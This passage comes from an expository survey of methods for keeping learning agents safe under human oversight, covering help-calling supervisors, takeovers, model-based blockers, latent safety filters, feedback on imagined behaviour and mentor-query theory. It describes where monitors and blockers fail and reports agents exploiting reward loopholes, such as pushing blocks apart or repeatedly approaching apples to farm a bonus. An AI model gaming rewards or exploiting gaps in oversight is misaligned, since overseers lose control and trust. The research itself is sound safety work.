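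The supervisor chooses how often to be called. For a rate of 1%, the system sets each of its two thresholds so that 1% of the robot's past states exceed it. In a simulated version of the ring task, the robot called for help at about this rate during training. Afterwards it succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts on its own, compared with 57 for a robot whose supervisor had watched constantly and decided when to step in. When the trained robots could still get help, both succeeded in all 20 attempts.

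A budget for calls to the supervisor sensibly protects their time, but it conflicts with the requirement that no catastrophic action be missed. The number of calls then depends on the supervisor's availability rather than the number of dangerous states. If 5% of states were dangerous, a 1% budget could leave many of them unwatched. Twenty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. That rate may be acceptable when a failure means that a ring misses its peg, because someone can pick the ring up.

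### When there is almost nothing to see

The formula for human time assumes that the human's last judgement is as good as the first, which is a strong assumption when catastrophes are rare. With ρ at 100,000 and 0.8 seconds per frame, a catastrophic action appears about once every 22 hours of watching. If the attempts came at random, about seven in ten eight-hour shifts would contain none. An overseer who stopped paying attention would let the next one through, and the program would store it as an example of a safe action.

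Hoque and colleagues measured how constant watching affects a supervisor's performance over a short period. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task for 350 time steps. In one condition, they watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to take over. In the others, the system called them when a robot needed help, and they played a memory card game between calls.

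| Who decided when the human took over | Takeovers | Tasks completed by the robots | Pairs found in the card game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human, watching constantly | 10.6 | 5.1 | not played |
| SafeDAgger, an older calling rule | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The robots completed less work when people watched them constantly than when people played a game until ThriftyDAgger called them. The constant watchers also reported more frustration and mental effort. Hoque and colleagues suspect that following three robots at once was difficult. Results were even worse with SafeDAgger, which called people too often.

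These results concern divided attention, and the robots often needed help. Hoque and colleagues did not measure whether people miss more errors after hours of watching a single system that rarely makes one. Someone overseeing a careful agent is in that situation, so the estimates of 110 days and 2.5 years may be too optimistic about label quality as well as the human's patience.

### What a takeover teaches

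When a human blocks an action in HIRL, the agent learns that the action is penalized but has to find a better one by trial and error. In a takeover, the human also shows the agent what to do instead, often for several seconds. If the human starts early enough, a takeover can prevent some harm that a single substitute action cannot, such as a car collision that only sustained braking can avoid.

Takeovers became common in robotics partly because sharing control had worked badly. DAgger, an older method, uses a weighted coin toss at each step to decide whether the human's action or the learner's takes effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this makes the controls feel delayed, so people overcorrect and the learner copies their overcorrections. In their method, the human takes over when the learner gets into trouble, steers back to safety without interference,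 and then returns control. The learner imitates only these recoveries and an initial set of demonstrations.

Kelly and colleagues tried this on a real car, which had to weave between simulated parked cars while a safety driver sat ready. A second driver took over by turning a steering wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. In the final tests, the car trained with their method had no collisions and never left the road. With DAgger, it had one collision and left the road once. With imitation alone, it had one collision and left the road six times. They caution that there was too little driving to draw firm conclusions, and that their method is unsuitable where a human cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

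The moments when people take over can also help identify dangerous states. Kelly and colleagues recorded how much an ensemble of networks disagreed at each takeover and used the values from later takeovers to set a threshold for danger. In simulation, the trained policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from states above the threshold as from states below it. A system could use such a threshold to decide when to call a human, although Kelly and colleagues used it only to evaluate the trained policy.

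Takeovers can reduce the amount of data a human has to provide without reducing the time spent watching. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which four people taught a simulated drone to land on a small platform. The drone landed successfully 76% of the time after 20 full demonstrations, and 90% of the time after 10 demonstrations and 10 flights in which the person only corrected mistakes. Across all the training lengths tested, the combined method needed 32% less human data on average. That figure counts only the time a person spent flying the drone, and Goecks and colleagues acknowledge that the person also had to supervise the rest of every flight.

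All these methods assume that the human's corrections are worth copying. *RLIF* (2023) drops this assumption and learns from the human's decision to intervene, which the agent treats as a negative reward. The human then only needs to recognise that something is going wrong, as in HIRL. Unlike HIRL's penalty, this one comes after the agent has got into trouble, and *RLIF* leaves the safety of such training to future work.

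### Fifteen minutes with a mobile robot

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) combined several of these ideas and trained real robots in a few minutes. It used a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot. The delivery robot had to travel along a corridor, avoid obstacles and people, and stop if someone suddenly stepped in front of it. Both robots had to follow a person across an empty car park.

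The robots started with no training and received no task reward. Five times a second, the robot chose an action, and a person with a joystick could replace it with a different one. Each takeover taught the robot in two ways. The policy learned to imitate the human's action, and a second network, which estimates the value of actions, learned to give the human's action a value of +1 and the robot's overridden action a value of −1. The network's training error for a takeover is

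(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_robot) + 1)²,

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s. If the network gave both actions a value of 0, the error would be 2, and training would push the two values apart. HG-DAgger uses only the human's action, so its learner never finds out directly which action the human rejected.

The robot also learns from steps when nobody intervenes, by adjusting the value of each action towards γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Suppose the robot drives towards a wall and the human takes over just before it hits. Turning away now has a value of +1, so the step that brought the robot to the wall gets a value close to +1. The takeover marks the last action as bad but not the approach. In *RLIF*, by contrast, the negative reward at a takeover also lowers the estimated return of the steps before it. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −1 lowers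 the estimated return ten steps earlier by about 0.9.

Each robot trained for 2,000 steps, which took about 7 minutes of human supervision and less than 15 minutes in total, including delays for computation. Peng and colleagues compared these robots with ones that only imitated about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations, and tested each skill 20 times.

| Test | Imitation alone | With takeovers |
|---|---|---|
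| Corridor without obstacles | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a person walking nearby | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Following a person through a sharp turn (four-legged robot) | 0% | 100% |

The robots that imitated demonstrations tended to get stuck in positions those demonstrations didn't cover, such as facing a wall. When a robot that learned from takeovers got into such a position, the human could show it the way out.

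Seven minutes is a tiny fraction of the time HIRL would need for a hard Atari game, but Peng and colleagues had a different aim. They wanted a robot that could do its job, and they removed the human once training was over. The delivery robot still hit something or got stuck in 2 of its 20 tests with a person walking nearby. A human also sees only the most common problems in 7 minutes. A danger that arises once in 100,000 steps would probably not appear in 2,000 steps.

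### Teaching a program when to intervene

In October 2026, *UniIntervene++* trained a second agent, the scheduler, to decide when the first one needs help. The first agent is a robot arm that learns by reinforcement learning to do a task such as plugging in a USB connector or folding a towel. The scheduler repeatedly chooses whether to let the arm follow its own policy, guide it towards a point on the path of a successful demonstration, or run a program that plans movements and grips from the positions of the objects. A human can override any of these choices at any time.

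The scheduler also learns by reinforcement learning. It receives the task reward, minus penalties for each use of assistance and for letting any one choice run too long. It regularly leaves the arm unassisted for a short period, because if it always picked whatever worked best, it might rely on assistance forever and never detect that the arm had improved. These unassisted periods grow longer after repeated successes and shorter after unsafe failures.

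On five tasks with one type of robot arm, the trained policies succeeded in 89.67% of attempts on average, compared with 83.67% for the best earlier methods. A human controlled the arm for only 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% for one of those earlier methods, which relies on a person for all corrections. The arm still received some kind of assistance for 56.04% of the steps, nearly all of it from the two automatic methods.

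The arm needed less help as it improved. In a ring-moving task, its own policy was in control about 36% of the time early in training and 91% at the end, while its success rate rose from zero to 88%. Much of this depended on the hand-designed movement program. The researchers tested removing the program on two tasks, and the arm never succeeded at either without it.

The 0.77% is the share of steps a human controlled and excludes time spent only watching. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, and the human was in control for 0.30% of that, or about 24 seconds. If a person had to be ready to take over throughout, the human time under the HIRL formula was still 131 minutes. The scheduler also left that person very little to do, and staying attentive may be hardest in that situation.

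The scheduler could not replace a human overseer in preventing irreparable harm. It learns when to intervene from which choices lead to success, so some failures have to happen first, and it deliberately withholds assistance to test the arm. Its reward also depends on completing the task, and a robot can fold a towel correctly while endangering someone nearby. In these experiments, people had to step in mainly early in training, when the inexperienced arm was most likely to enter an unsafe state.

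## Foreseeing catastrophes with a learned model of the environment

A person can foresee a collision and take over early enough to prevent it, when a last-second block would be too late. A dynamics model gives a program a similar ability. The model learns from past experience to predict the results of a sequence of actions, so the program can test a plan in simulation before the agent carries it out and can detect a danger while there is still time to avoid it. The simulation can also produce examples of dangerous behaviour for a person to judge without putting anyone at risk.

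### Looking several steps ahead

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, added lookahead to HIRL. Their method is called MBHI, short for model-based reinforcement learning with human intervention. As in HIRL, a person labels some of the agent's early experience and a classifier learns from the labels. But MBHI trains four blockers instead of one, along with four dynamics models. Before every action, the program does the following:

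1. Each dynamics model predicts the next several steps, assuming that the agent follows its current policy.
2. Each blocker gives every predicted step a danger score between 0 and 1.
3. For each step, the program averages the scores over all pairs of a blocker and a dynamics model.
4. The program compares the highest of these averages with a threshold. If it is lower, the agent acts as it chose. Otherwise, a planner chooses a different action.

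Suppose the averages for five predicted steps are 0.01, 0.05, 0.30, 0.97 and 0.99. With the threshold of 0.96 used in the simpler tasks, MBHI would block the action. A blocker that checked only the first step would score the action 0.01 and allow it.

The planner generates 128 sequences of ten actions and improves them over several rounds. It favours sequences that have a high predicted reward and low danger scores and that stay far from recorded catastrophes. The agent takes only the first action of the best sequence, and then the program checks again. This method, called model predictive control, removes the need for a fixed substitute action such as "up" in Pong, since few tasks have one.

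Averaging the scores can let one confident error prevent a block. Four blockers and four dynamics models make 16 pairs. If 15 pairs give a step a score of 1 and the last gives it 0, the average is 0.94, just below the threshold, and the agent goes ahead. Using the highest of the 16 scores would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

MBHI looks ahead using the agent's current policy, so it may block one agent from taking an action and allow another to take it in the same state. Xu and colleagues found that MBHI intervened less often far from an obstacle, where the agent could still turn away on its own. This use of the agent's policy partly addresses Moldovan and Abbeel's objection that a list of forbidden actions cannot capture safety, because an action's safety depends on what the agent does next.

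### How far ahead is far enough

Xu and colleagues tested MBHI on five simulated control tasks.

| Task | Catastrophe | Steps of lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| PuckWorld-H | A puck that can stop at once enters a forbidden area | 1 |
| PuckWorld-L | A puck that brakes slowly enters the same area | 10 |
| Reacher | A two-part arm touches a vertical bar | 8 |
| Ant-Limit | A four-legged robot crosses one of two boundaries | 10 |
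| Ant-Block | A four-legged robot runs into an obstacle | 10 |

The two puck tasks show what determines the necessary lookahead. The puck's top speed is 0.025 units per step. In PuckWorld-L it can slow down by at most 0.002 units per step in each step, so it needs about 12 steps to stop and travels roughly

0.025² / (2 × 0.002) ≈ 0.16 units

while braking. At full speed it covers that distance in just over 6 steps. A lookahead of 7 steps would therefore barely be enough, and 10 steps leave a small margin. In CoinRun, the lookahead would have to extend from before the jump to the landing.

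Xu and colleagues compared MBHI with a version of HIRL that had the same blockers and planner but no lookahead. This version prevented catastrophes in PuckWorld-H, the only one of the five tasks in which they are locally avoidable, but did not do so reliably in the other four. MBHI also worked when the agent had to avoid the danger in advance. Xu and colleagues graph running totals rather than giving exact counts, and they describe MBHI's total in PuckWorld as almost zero, so even in the simplest tasks it did not quite reach HIRL's goal of no catastrophic actions.

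The two methods differ in more than lookahead. MBHI also penalizes the agent more as it gets closer to danger, and rewards it for exploring places where the dynamics models disagree, unless the blockers classify those places as dangerous. In PuckWorld-H, where both methods checked one step ahead, MBHI learned faster, which Xu and colleagues attribute to this exploration.

Both methods stored dangerous and safe experience separately and trained on equal amounts of each, so that the agent would not forget the danger. According to Xu and colleagues, this is why even the HIRL agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight in tasks where blocking came too late.

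Xu and colleagues varied the lookahead in the puck tasks and found that its exact length hardly mattered once it was long enough, though a longer one mainly took more computing time. But someone still has to know the task well enough to choose a sufficient length, which they list among the method's limitations.

The human only had to label contact with the obstacle, not the actions that led to it. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, and each task took 3 to 5 hours. Under HIRL's formula for human labor, most of the human's time goes to waiting for catastrophes to happen. Xu and colleagues shortened the wait by sometimes starting the agent next to the obstacle and by not penalizing it for collisions, so that it did not learn to stay away.

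This works in a simulator, where collisions are harmless. For real machines, they suggest using records of past accidents. They add that the person could also intercept a move just before contact, but then the label has to mean that the agent could not be saved after that move, so the person again has to judge when it is too late.

### A planning agent with an ordinary blocker

Prakash and colleagues used a dynamics model to speed up the agent's learning, not to help the blocker predict further ahead. Their agent explored at random for 50 episodes while the dynamics model learned, and then used the model to plan its actions for 150 more. Its successful attempts served as examples for a second, model-free agent, which then continued to learn by trial and error for 1,000 episodes.

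They counted catastrophes in two small games. In GridWorld, a four-by-four grid, the agent had to avoid fire, and in the island game described earlier, it had to avoid water.

| Agent | GridWorld | Island game |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planning first | 49 | 100 |
| Planning first with blocker | 7 | 22 |

In GridWorld, planning before acting reduced catastrophes about as much as adding a blocker did. In the island game, the blocker prevented few of the model-free agent's catastrophes, even though a blocker trained on 1,000 steps of such an agent's data had caught 96% of catastrophic actions in a test. Test results were a poor predictor of performance during training for the planning agent's blocker too.

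Prakash and colleagues think the planning agent gave its blocker more varied examples. They also expect an agent that learns quickly to stay safe more often when the blocker fails. Their experiment does not show how much each effect contributed. They suggest reusing the dynamics model and the blocker for new tasks in the same environment, since the physics and the dangers would stay the same. A household robot that had learned not to knock things over could start its next job with that knowledge.

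### Finding the point of no return

MBHI checks whether the agent's current policy leads to a catastrophe. Another approach checks whether any policy could still prevent one. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this check to a robot arm that handles an open bag of Skittles. If the arm pulls the closed end of the bag up too fast, the sweets will spill no matter what the arm does next, even though none have fallen out yet.

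Their dynamics model is a world model, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how the numbers will change. People labelled only images in which a failure was already visible. From these labels, a classifier learned a safety margin ℓ(z) for each latent state z, which is negative if the failure has happened. A second network then learned the value

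V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where z′ is the next state and the maximum is over all the actions the robot could take. V(z) is the worst margin the robot will experience if it does its best from now on. Suppose that the sweets are still in the bag, with a margin of 0.5, and that the three possible actions lead to states with values of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. Then V(z) is −0.1, so the robot is already too late.

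Before each action, the program predicts the next state and its value. If the value is above a small positive limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a policy trained to maximise safety takes over. The program uses the world model to work out which actions lead to a spill, so people don't have to.

In a simulated test, the arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one failed attempt, the value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks started to tip, but the classifier only detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced the share of attempts where a block fell, from 36% to 20%, and raised the share of safe successes from 64% to 80%. An alternative filter that estimated the risk of failure reduced the share with a fallen block to 22% when its threshold was strict, but the arm then left 70% of its attempts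 unfinished.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter with the real bag, using a robot policy they had deliberately trained to lift the bag by its closed end. The filter reduced spills by 63.6% over 15 attempts, which is consistent with a fall from 11 spills to 4. All but one of the remaining spills lost less than 5% of the sweets. The filter clearly improved safety, but one in five attempts at the simulated task still failed.

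The world model also had to learn what a spill looks like. Its training data contained 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 sequences in which someone deliberately spilled the sweets. People therefore have to cause enough failures in training before the method can prevent them during a robot's later work.

### Feedback on imagined behaviour

A dynamics model can also show people dangerous situations that have never occurred. Leike and colleagues had suggested asking for feedback on such hypothetical events. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned this into a method called ReQueST. It has three stages:

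1. A dynamics model learns from recorded behaviour in the environment.
2. The program creates short imagined trajectories and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns from these labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the model's judgements.
3. The agent uses both models to plan its actions in the real environment.

The second stage aims for trajectories from which the reward model can learn the most. The program looks for four kinds:

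- **Uncertain:** The reward model consists of several networks, and they disagree about the trajectory.
- **Highly rewarded:** The reward model gives it a very high score, which may be a mistake that an agent could exploit.
- **Poorly rewarded:** The reward model gives it a very low score, so the person can check whether it really is unsafe.
- **New:** It differs from everything the person has labelled so far.

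To find each one, the program maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) measures how well the trajectory τ fits the description, p(τ) is its probability according to the dynamics model, and λ sets the importance of realism. If λ is too low, the person may see a meaningless picture. If it is too high, the program cannot move far from familiar situations.

One experiment used a map with a goal and a trap. During training the agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, and in the final test it started in the upper right corner, near the trap. Agents that had learned only from labels on their real movements never reached the goal in the final test and ended in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

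The highly rewarded trajectories also exposed a mistake in the reward model. The first demonstrations went up and to the right towards the goal, so the model predicted even higher rewards for positions further in that direction. The program showed these positions to the person, who labelled them neutral.

This test was very favourable to ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues programmed the correct dynamics by hand, so no model had to learn them, and the program could simulate the agent anywhere on the map. They also chose the starting positions so that ordinary training would miss the trap. When the agent started training and testing in the same place, ReQueST did no better than learning from real movements, and sometimes worse.

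The second test was a car racing game with a dynamics model that learned from images. Realistic trajectories worked best, and low-reward ones mattered most because the car seldom left the road without them. In both tests, a program simulated the person. The racing model learned from random driving, which may include unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues respond that one dynamics model can be used for many later tasks, and that it could learn from safe demonstrations or past failures instead.

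With ReQueST, an agent can learn that something is unsafe without having done it, but it may still do it if the reward is larger than the penalty. In the racing game, the car gained 10 points for reaching a new stretch of road and lost 1 point for each step off the road. It could cut across the grass for nine steps to reach one new stretch and still gain a point. A side-constraint against leaving the road would rule this out.

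### The test in a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a more complex simulated world. The agent sees a small arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge.

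Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours, with instructions not to fall. Their 160 hours produced about 15,000 trajectories for the dynamics model. A contractor then watched imagined clips and drew a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. The curve was supposed to rise as the agent approached an apple and drop to the minimum as soon as it came close to the edge. Drawing the curves took eight hours for 500 clips of random behaviour and two more for 200 clips chosen because the reward model gave them very high or very low scores.

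The finished agent planned by simulating 128 random sequences of 100 actions. It picked the sequence with the highest predicted return, carried out its first 50 actions, and planned again. For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained an ordinary model-free agent with the true rewards of 1 point for each apple and −1 for a fall.

| | ReQueST | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Apples eaten, out of 3 | 2 | 3 |
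| Falls before the agent was trained | 3 to 20 times fewer | More than 900, even in the easiest case |
| Who fell during training | Human contractors only | The agent |

The ordinary agent learned the task better, but only after hundreds of falls. When Rahtz and colleagues penalized each fall by 5 or 10 points, it failed to learn the task at all. An agent that moved at random ate one apple on average and fell in about half of its attempts, so the ReQueST agent had learned something about both the apples and the edge.

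All of ReQueST's falls during training were the contractors' mistakes. Rahtz and colleagues did not try hard to prevent these and think that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. They also repeated the process without the trajectories that contained an unsafe state, and the resulting agent was about as safe as before. A dynamics model trained without any falls can therefore support safe behaviour, at least when people can judge the danger by seeing only the edge.

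In another version of the arena, touching either of two red blocks was unsafe. The distance between the blocks determined the reward the environment sent to the agent. The ordinary agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the attempt, and collected almost no apples. The ReQueST agent got its rewards from the reward model, so it had no incentive to move the blocks. It was the only agent that could do the task, although it too touched the blocks at times, especially in the smaller arenas.

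The reward model also had a loophole. The contractors' curves rewarded the agent for being near an apple, not for eating it, so Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus whenever the predicted reward was high then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

They also found it hard to predict from the models alone how well the agent would perform, so they chose the reward model's settings by testing the resulting agents in the actual arena. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in the real world, where a bad choice of settings could cause an accident.

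The 170 hours of human work are far more than the 4.4 hours HIRL took for Pong, but the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The contractors could also work in parallel and did not have to stop a learning agent in time. This approach needs many people who can explore safely. Rahtz and colleagues give helicopter flight as an example of a task for which only a few experts could provide the data.

### Driving inside the simulator

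ReQueST uses a lot of computing time to search for useful trajectories, and the person has to wait for each new round. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) let a person create the trajectories instead. In their method, DROPJ, the person drives a car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately visits unsafe states, such as the grass beside the road. The person then compares pairs of clips from these drives and says whether each clip is safe. If both are, the person chooses the better one.

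The reward model learns more from a choice made for safety. As described in the first section, it predicts the probability that a person prefers one clip as σ(d), where d is the difference between the clips' total rewards. Normally the target for a preferred clip is 1. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest a target of 1 if the other clip is unsafe and 0.75 if both are safe. A target of 0.75 is met when

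d = ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1,

so training stops pushing the two rewards apart at that point. A target of 1 has no such limit, and training continues to increase the difference. With several kinds of danger, the developer can rank them, for example by setting a higher target for avoiding other cars than for avoiding potholes.

In tests with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that creating the trajectories this way took much less computing time and could improve the agent's driving. Giving reasons could make the agent significantly safer, but sometimes worsened its performance or another kind of safety. The researchers also present a proof that their reward models put safety first, but it shows only that safety judgements affect training more strongly, which doesn't guarantee this. The car still chooses the plan with the highest total reward, so enough progress along the road can outweigh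 a brief collision. When both clips are unsafe, the basic version treats them as equally good, even if one shows a wheel on the grass and the other a long drive across it.

Newer simulators can replace more real practice. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies entirely inside a model that generates video of what the robot's cameras would show. It estimates task reward and unsafe contact separately, and limits unsafe contact during training instead of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. This is meant to complete more tasks with fewer collisions, without real trials that could damage the robot. The video model generates short chunks, each based on the one before, so it has to continue from its own imperfect output even though it learned from clean recordings.

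### When the simulation is wrong

All these methods depend on accurate predictions near danger, where there is usually the least data. Predicting further ahead gives earlier warnings, but they are less reliable because errors build up with each step. If each predicted step had an independent 99% chance of being right, a 10-step prediction would be right about 90% of the time and a 100-step prediction about 37%.

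Rahtz and colleagues saw such errors in their 3D world. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. If no red block was visible at the start, the model generated blocks in arbitrary places. More data helped, but even a model trained on 100,000 trajectories had some of these faults, so the researchers suspected that the model's design was the main limit. The simulation was therefore not good enough to prove an agent safe before release.

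The effect of a gap in the data depends on what is missing. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for a simulated car on data in which it only went straight or turned left, so their filter treated failure as unavoidable whenever the car could escape only by turning right. That error only makes the car too cautious. A model trained without examples of a danger can cause the opposite error. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that world models can wrongly predict harmless outcomes for unfamiliar situations. The filter then overestimates how safe the robot is and can miss even kinds of failure that it has learned about.

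Compression can also make a filter miss dangers. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can only distinguish situations that still differ after the world model has compressed them. Suppose the compressed state does not record whether a cup is full. The filter must then treat full and empty cups alike, so it either lets the robot spill some full cups or stops it from tilting even empty ones. Developers can reduce this problem by using the safety labels when they train the world model, or by training a separate network on the labels to compress the images.

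The filter can also become more cautious when the model has recently been wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with what the robot then observes and uses the errors to estimate a range of states the robot might be in. The filter then judges safety by the worst state in that range. If the predicted state has a value of 0.5 but the range includes one with a value of −0.1, the filter uses −0.1 and intervenes. This helps when errors build up gradually, but it offers less protection when the first wrong prediction leads to a catastrophe, because no earlier error has widened the range.

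Human feedback on imagined behaviour does not correct errors in the dynamics model, because the person sees only the simulation. If the model shows a robot crossing a weak bridge safely, the person will approve, and the reward model will learn that crossing is good. ReQueST's search for highly rewarded trajectories reveals mistakes in the reward model, but it does not compare the simulation with reality. A planner makes this worse because it chooses the most promising of many simulated plans, and some look promising only because the simulation is wrong.

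### Dangers without warning

An agent can learn to avoid a cliff without falling off, because a person can see the agent approaching the edge. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such intermediate state. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor is safe until it opens its gripper, and the cup breaks moments later. If the training data contain only safe behaviour, they include nothing like a dropped cup for the dynamics model to learn from.

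One proposal is to have the agent practise with plastic cups and hope that its model generalises to porcelain. Kazantzidis and colleagues likewise recommend that the data include past failures or controlled versions of them, such as a car gently running into a foam barrier. For a danger like a cliff, they would label the area near it as unsafe. Such substitutes work only for dangers that someone has thought of, and the model must still correctly predict how the real danger differs from the harmless version, for example that a porcelain cup will break where a plastic one bounces.

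The robot might also avoid dropping the cup simply because all the behaviour that earned high rewards involved holding it. Rahtz and colleagues note that this did not work with the red blocks. The blocks stood between the agent and the apples, so the agent had to know that touching them was bad.

People must also recognise the danger when the program shows it to them. In the 3D test, the contractors had instructions to give a neutral score to any clip that was too blurred to understand. This is a reasonable rule for apples, but it means that a danger the model cannot render clearly counts as harmless. Treating unclear clips as unsafe would be more cautious, but it would also keep the agent away from places that are merely hard to simulate.

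Better pictures would not solve the problem for every task. Reddy and colleagues give the examples of running a public transport system and planning a long course of drug treatment, where a person may be unable to tell good behaviour from bad even with an accurate account of it. Rahtz and colleagues think it was reasonable to rely on human recognition for the tasks agents had when they wrote, but they expect it to fail for future systems that tamper with their own rewards in ways people cannot detect. Both groups, like Leike and colleagues, suggest that other AI systems would then have to help.

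## What can be proved when the agent may ask for help

Blockers and learned simulators are least reliable in situations unlike their training data, where an agent could stop and ask a person what to do. Several researchers have worked out when this keeps an agent safe and how often it has to ask. They usually call the person a mentor. A mentor responds only when the agent asks, unlike an overseer, who watches every action. In this work, a catastrophe is any irreparable harm, whether or not a person would recognise it in advance.

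### Why the usual guarantees do not apply

Theorists often measure learning by regret, the best policy's total reward minus the agent's. They count an algorithm as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the average loss per step approaches zero. For example, an agent with a regret of √T loses 100 points over 10,000 steps and 1,000 points over a million, so its average loss per step falls from 0.01 points to 0.001.

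Without help, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal reward if a single unknown action can cause a permanent loss. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two environments. In the first, the agent earns 1 point per step as long as it chooses action a, but if it ever chooses b, it enters a trap where it earns nothing forever. In the second, a and b are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in can only guess, so it falls into the trap half the time and on average loses about half of the possible reward, however long it runs.

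Theorists can avoid the problem of traps by assuming ergodicity, which rules them out, or by assuming that someone resets the agent after each attempt. They can also compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. By that measure, an agent in a trap where every action earns nothing has no further regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to succeed in a broad enough range of environments explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter.

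### Measuring the chance of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the sum of rewards with a product. In each round, the agent observes an input x describing its situation, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor's action takes effect and the agent sees what it was. The payoff μ(x, y) of action y is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving all T rounds is therefore the product of the T payoffs. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the same inputs minus the agent's.

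This regret has to approach zero in total, not just on average. Suppose each of 10,000 rounds carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The average loss per round is 0.01, but the chance of surviving them all is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because surviving a dangerous action does not reveal how dangerous it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

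|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where L is a constant. In other words, reusing the mentor's answer in a similar situation adds little risk. If L is 2 and the distance is 0.01, it adds at most 2 percentage points.

### Why asking too seldom can be fatal

Suppose a maintenance robot works on 100 kinds of machine. Each kind has a red and a green switch, one of which causes a fatal explosion, and knowing the safe switch on one kind doesn't help with any other. The mentor knows the safe switch on every kind. If the robot asks about 90 kinds and guesses the other 10, it survives with probability (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. If it asks the first time it meets each kind and remembers the answer, 100 questions keep it safe forever. That is 1% of its first 10,000 jobs and 0.01% of its first million. But if one job in 20 always involves a new kind of machine, the robot has to keep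 asking at that rate or it will soon be destroyed.

Plaut and colleagues proved that local generalization alone does not remove this problem. If any algorithm's number of questions grows more slowly than T, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as T grows. So there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the algorithm knows L and all the inputs in advance.

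Plaut and colleagues base their proof on situations where a wrong action carries only a tiny risk of death. If wrong actions were always fatal, local generalization would require situations with different right answers to be at least 1/L apart, and only a few of those fit between 0 and 1. They divide this interval into f equal sections and toss a coin to decide the right action in each. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is L/(2f). Asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. They choose f to be much larger than the number of questions, so the agent has to guess in most sections, but much smaller than the number of rounds, T, so the small risks add up.

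For example, with 100 million rounds, 10,000 questions, a million sections and L = 1, the agent can know the right action in at most 1% of the sections. It chooses wrongly in about 49.5 million rounds, at an average risk of 1 in 4 million each. Its chance of survival is about e^(−12.4), or 1 in 240,000.

### When the agent can learn to ask less

The mentor in that proof follows no pattern. The positive theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class of policies that the algorithm knows and that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues use two measures of simplicity:

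- **VC dimension:** The largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. For the 100 machines it is 100. If the green switch is right above some unknown voltage and the red one below it, the dimension is 1.
- **Littlestone dimension:** The number of mistakes that an adversary who chooses the inputs can force on even the best learner. For the voltage rule this is infinite, because the adversary can keep choosing voltages closer to the cut-off.

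The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension d, or a finite VC dimension d and inputs that are not too concentrated. The second condition means that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely. These are also conditions under which an agent can learn when mistakes are harmless. With local generalization, two possible actions and inputs made up of n numbers, the algorithm achieves

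expected regret of order (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T,

expected questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ),

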